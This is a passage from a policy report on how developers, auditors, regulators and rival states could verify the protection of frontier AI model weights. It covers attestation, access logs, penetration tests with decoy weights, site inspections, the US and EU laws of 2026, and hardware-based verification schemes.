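| A key goes to an unlisted machine | The auditor and the regulator, within an hour | Immediate inspection and a new key for the weights |
| An inspector finds a broken seal with no repair record | The regulator, at once | Immediate inspection of the server and its neighbours |
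| The log's keeper has signed two conflicting roots | Every relying party, at once | Inspection; earlier conclusions from the log no longer stand |

Mismatches will probably cause the most work. Suppose that faulty clocks and lost records affect 0.1% of key releases, and that the auditor therefore sees three mismatches a day, or about 1,100 a year. If the developer can explain 99% of them, inspectors would visit about once a month for the remaining 11. If it can explain only 90%, they would visit about twice a week. A trial period of a few months without penalties would make sense, so that both sides can learn which faults are common and the developer can fix them.

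It is safer for the parties to investigate every mismatch than to ignore a certain number of unexplained ones, because an allowance of ten a year would let a thief take the key ten times. Each investigation should start with the hidden fields of one log entry and go on, as needed, to the server's full records, the machine itself and interviews with staff, until the parties can attribute the mismatch to an error or a deliberate act.

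The developer also needs a reason to report failures honestly. If every report led to a fine, the developer would be better off with a log that detected less. In the systems that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators mostly reserved penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations and otherwise had the organisation agree to a repair plan. The American nuclear regulator uses companies' reports to send inspectors where problems are serious or keep recurring. An AI regulator could do the same, and keep its heaviest penalties for concealment.

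### Penetration tests and site visits

Attestation and access logs mostly cover the listed machines, so penetration testers should spend much of their time elsewhere. They could look for a forgotten backup, approach a partner cloud, or try to trick the lawyer who has emergency access to the keys. One of the regulatory models that Mitch and colleagues outline includes independent penetration tests by the government, whose testers may know methods that commercial teams do not.

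The target can be a decoy file as large as the real weights. Before the test, the auditor writes down which records each kind of attack should produce. During the test, the testers keep a timed list of their actions. If they steal the decoy and the records show how, the defences failed but the evidence worked. If they steal it without leaving a trace, the relying party also has to reconsider how far to trust clean records from before the test.

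A series of such tests gives a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the developer notices 18 of 20 staged thefts inside the attested perimeter, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If the other illustrative inputs to the clean-year calculation stay the same, the chance of an undetected theft after a clean year would be between 2.2% and 3.2%.

Inspectors visit sites to look for things that leave no digital record, such as an extra cable, a device attached to a memory module or a disk in a drawer. They can also talk to staff, since an engineer may remember a copy of the weights that no search has found. Some employees will speak only if their employer cannot find out, so the experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers, including anonymous ones.

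### What the law requires

American state laws rely mainly on developers' published descriptions of their security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. They may leave out details if publishing them would weaken security. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework. Attestations and logs could help show whether such a statement was true, but developers do not have to produce them.

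SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft with no known victims.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It does not prescribe attestations or access logs either. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. This could help a relying party choose a firm to run its verifier, but it would not oblige a developer to have its weight security audited.

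The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires companies whose models could pose large-scale risks to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. According to ASIS International, the security professionals' association, signatories must keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models. They must also prevent copying to unmanaged devices, inspect their sites regularly for unauthorized people and equipment, and specify the attackers they want to withstand. A developer that has already listed the copies of its weights and the attackers it wants to withstand has done much of what the code requires.

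The regulator still receives mostly descriptions. The European Commission lists safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents among the documents that companies submit, and the code requires only a high-level description of security measures in the framework. A developer could add attestation reports or a countersigned log root. Either would probably count in its favour, especially since the code's introduction welcomes new methods that achieve equal or better security. They could not prove compliance on their own, because the obligation also covers insider threats and the physical security of buildings.

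Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Commission can require any additional information necessary to demonstrate compliance. That wording seems broad enough to include attestation reports and access logs.

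### The Commission's requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which is probably too late, and describes two sets. One, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks.

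The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

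Companies risk a fine for misleading replies, so their written replies are more reliable than press releases, but they are still the company's own account. The Commission could test a reply with little effort by asking for one day's attestation reports and log entries, along with the exceptions in force that day. It should choose a past date at random. The company would then have to produce the records, which could take only days if they are well kept, or admit that it doesn't have them.

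Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on providers' statements. These are for examining models, not the security of the developer's data centres. If a developer had to place its weights in one, it would become another location to protect and list in the inventory.

### What developers give outsiders now

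There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google giving an outsider attestation reports or access logs for its model weights. A developer might do so under a confidential contract, but the public could not rely on that evidence without knowing it existed.

The closest existing examples serve other purposes. Apple and Google use attestation to protect users' data, OpenAI opened its records to METR only after an incident, and FlashProve does not show who has had access to the weights.

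One reason may be that, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, confidential computing is typically still impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. But a developer does not have to start with all its servers. The example developer could start by putting the separate key for its 232 backup files, a key it might use only a few times a year, under accountable decryption. It could then let an auditor read every log entry, with almost no loss of performance and without revealing how many servers it runs.

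### Agreements between states

If two rival states agreed to protect the weights of their most capable models from criminals and third countries, each would want evidence that the other was complying. But each might also use an inspection to steal the other's weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

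Their proposed method has three steps:

1. The inspected state's data centre produces hashes of its data and programs as it works.
2. The state later brings a selection of the real data to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the agreed checks and release only the results.

The same method could work for access logs and attestation reports. The hashes could come from the AI chips' existing confidential mode or from separate devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new functions in the chips. Manufacturers would need several years to put such functions into a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, and inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Manufacturers can make network devices with older, simpler processes,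 and the devices might be ready after several months of focused work.

Other researchers want to build the checks into AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that report their location, encrypt their links with one another or run only with a valid licence. Encrypted links would also make weights harder to steal during training. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" that can enforce rules and verify claims about how the chip is used. An enclosure around the processor would erase its secrets and disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. The paper lists protection against weight theft as one use.

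Ammann and Dalrymple think that a three-year programme with about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about the remaining work, which includes resisting tampering by states, protecting the chip owner's secrets and supporting many kinds of chips and networks.

Rival states might not need a chip that both trust. An optical splitter, a passive part with no software, can send a copy of the data centre's traffic to a small device built by the inspecting state. The device sends only hashes of that traffic back to the inspecting state. A second splitter copies everything the device sends to the inspected state, which can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device has added nothing. To remove signals hidden in the timing or the light, the inspected state can retransmit the hashes through its own equipment.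 A third splitter then lets the inspecting state check that the hashes arrived unchanged. Each side trusts its own electronics, and both need to examine only the optical parts.

This argument is convincing for the monitoring devices, because either side can detect if the other uses its equipment to cheat. Both states would still need guards and inspections, and would have to know where all the data centres are. A splitter also cannot record weights carried out on a disk.

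Such an agreement may be possible even though Ansari found none of 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator. Ansari rated the mechanisms individually, whereas Harack and colleagues combine several of them with mutual inspections and years of preparation. Ansari's finding concerns control over how models are used, not theft, but some of the threats are the same. For example, an operator could subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs. For now, a state should not accept attestations alone as evidence about a rival's data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests adding sensors that measure power consumption from outside the machines. These might reveal an undeclared training run, but probably not the copying of a 1 TB file.

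### Costs, dependence and new ways in

The example developer would have to pay for auditors, inspectors and witnesses, and for extra servers to make up for the slower confidential mode. This seems affordable for a company that trains frontier models, but much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company. The law only partly corrects this. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of training a leading model. The EU limits fines to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives large developers a much stronger incentive.

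Governments could also buy AI services only from companies that provide this evidence, or insurers could charge those companies less. Ammann and Dalrymple compare the AI market with the used-car market before cars had odometers, when honest sellers could not prove how far a car had been driven. Developers with good security might likewise welcome a way to prove it, but those with weak security have no such reason to take part, so voluntary schemes will probably attract the companies that need checking least.

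Regulators that rely on attestation depend on the chips' manufacturers. They cannot easily change this, but they can require an open format for the evidence so that several firms can write verifiers.

Monitoring equipment can give attackers a way to steal weights. A network device attached to a cable that carries unencrypted weights could read them. An attacker who obtained the outside verifier's records would learn which machines hold the weights and which run old firmware. The chips that Ammann and Dalrymple propose need software updates, and whoever controlled the updates could change the rules on every chip. The chips' tamper protection might also let a saboteur disable a whole data centre.

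The developer should therefore give monitoring devices one-way connections where possible, list them in its inventory and include them in penetration tests. The detailed records should stay on the developer's premises. If a monitoring device could read the weights or change a server's software, the developer should refuse to install it and offer the relying party another form of evidence.
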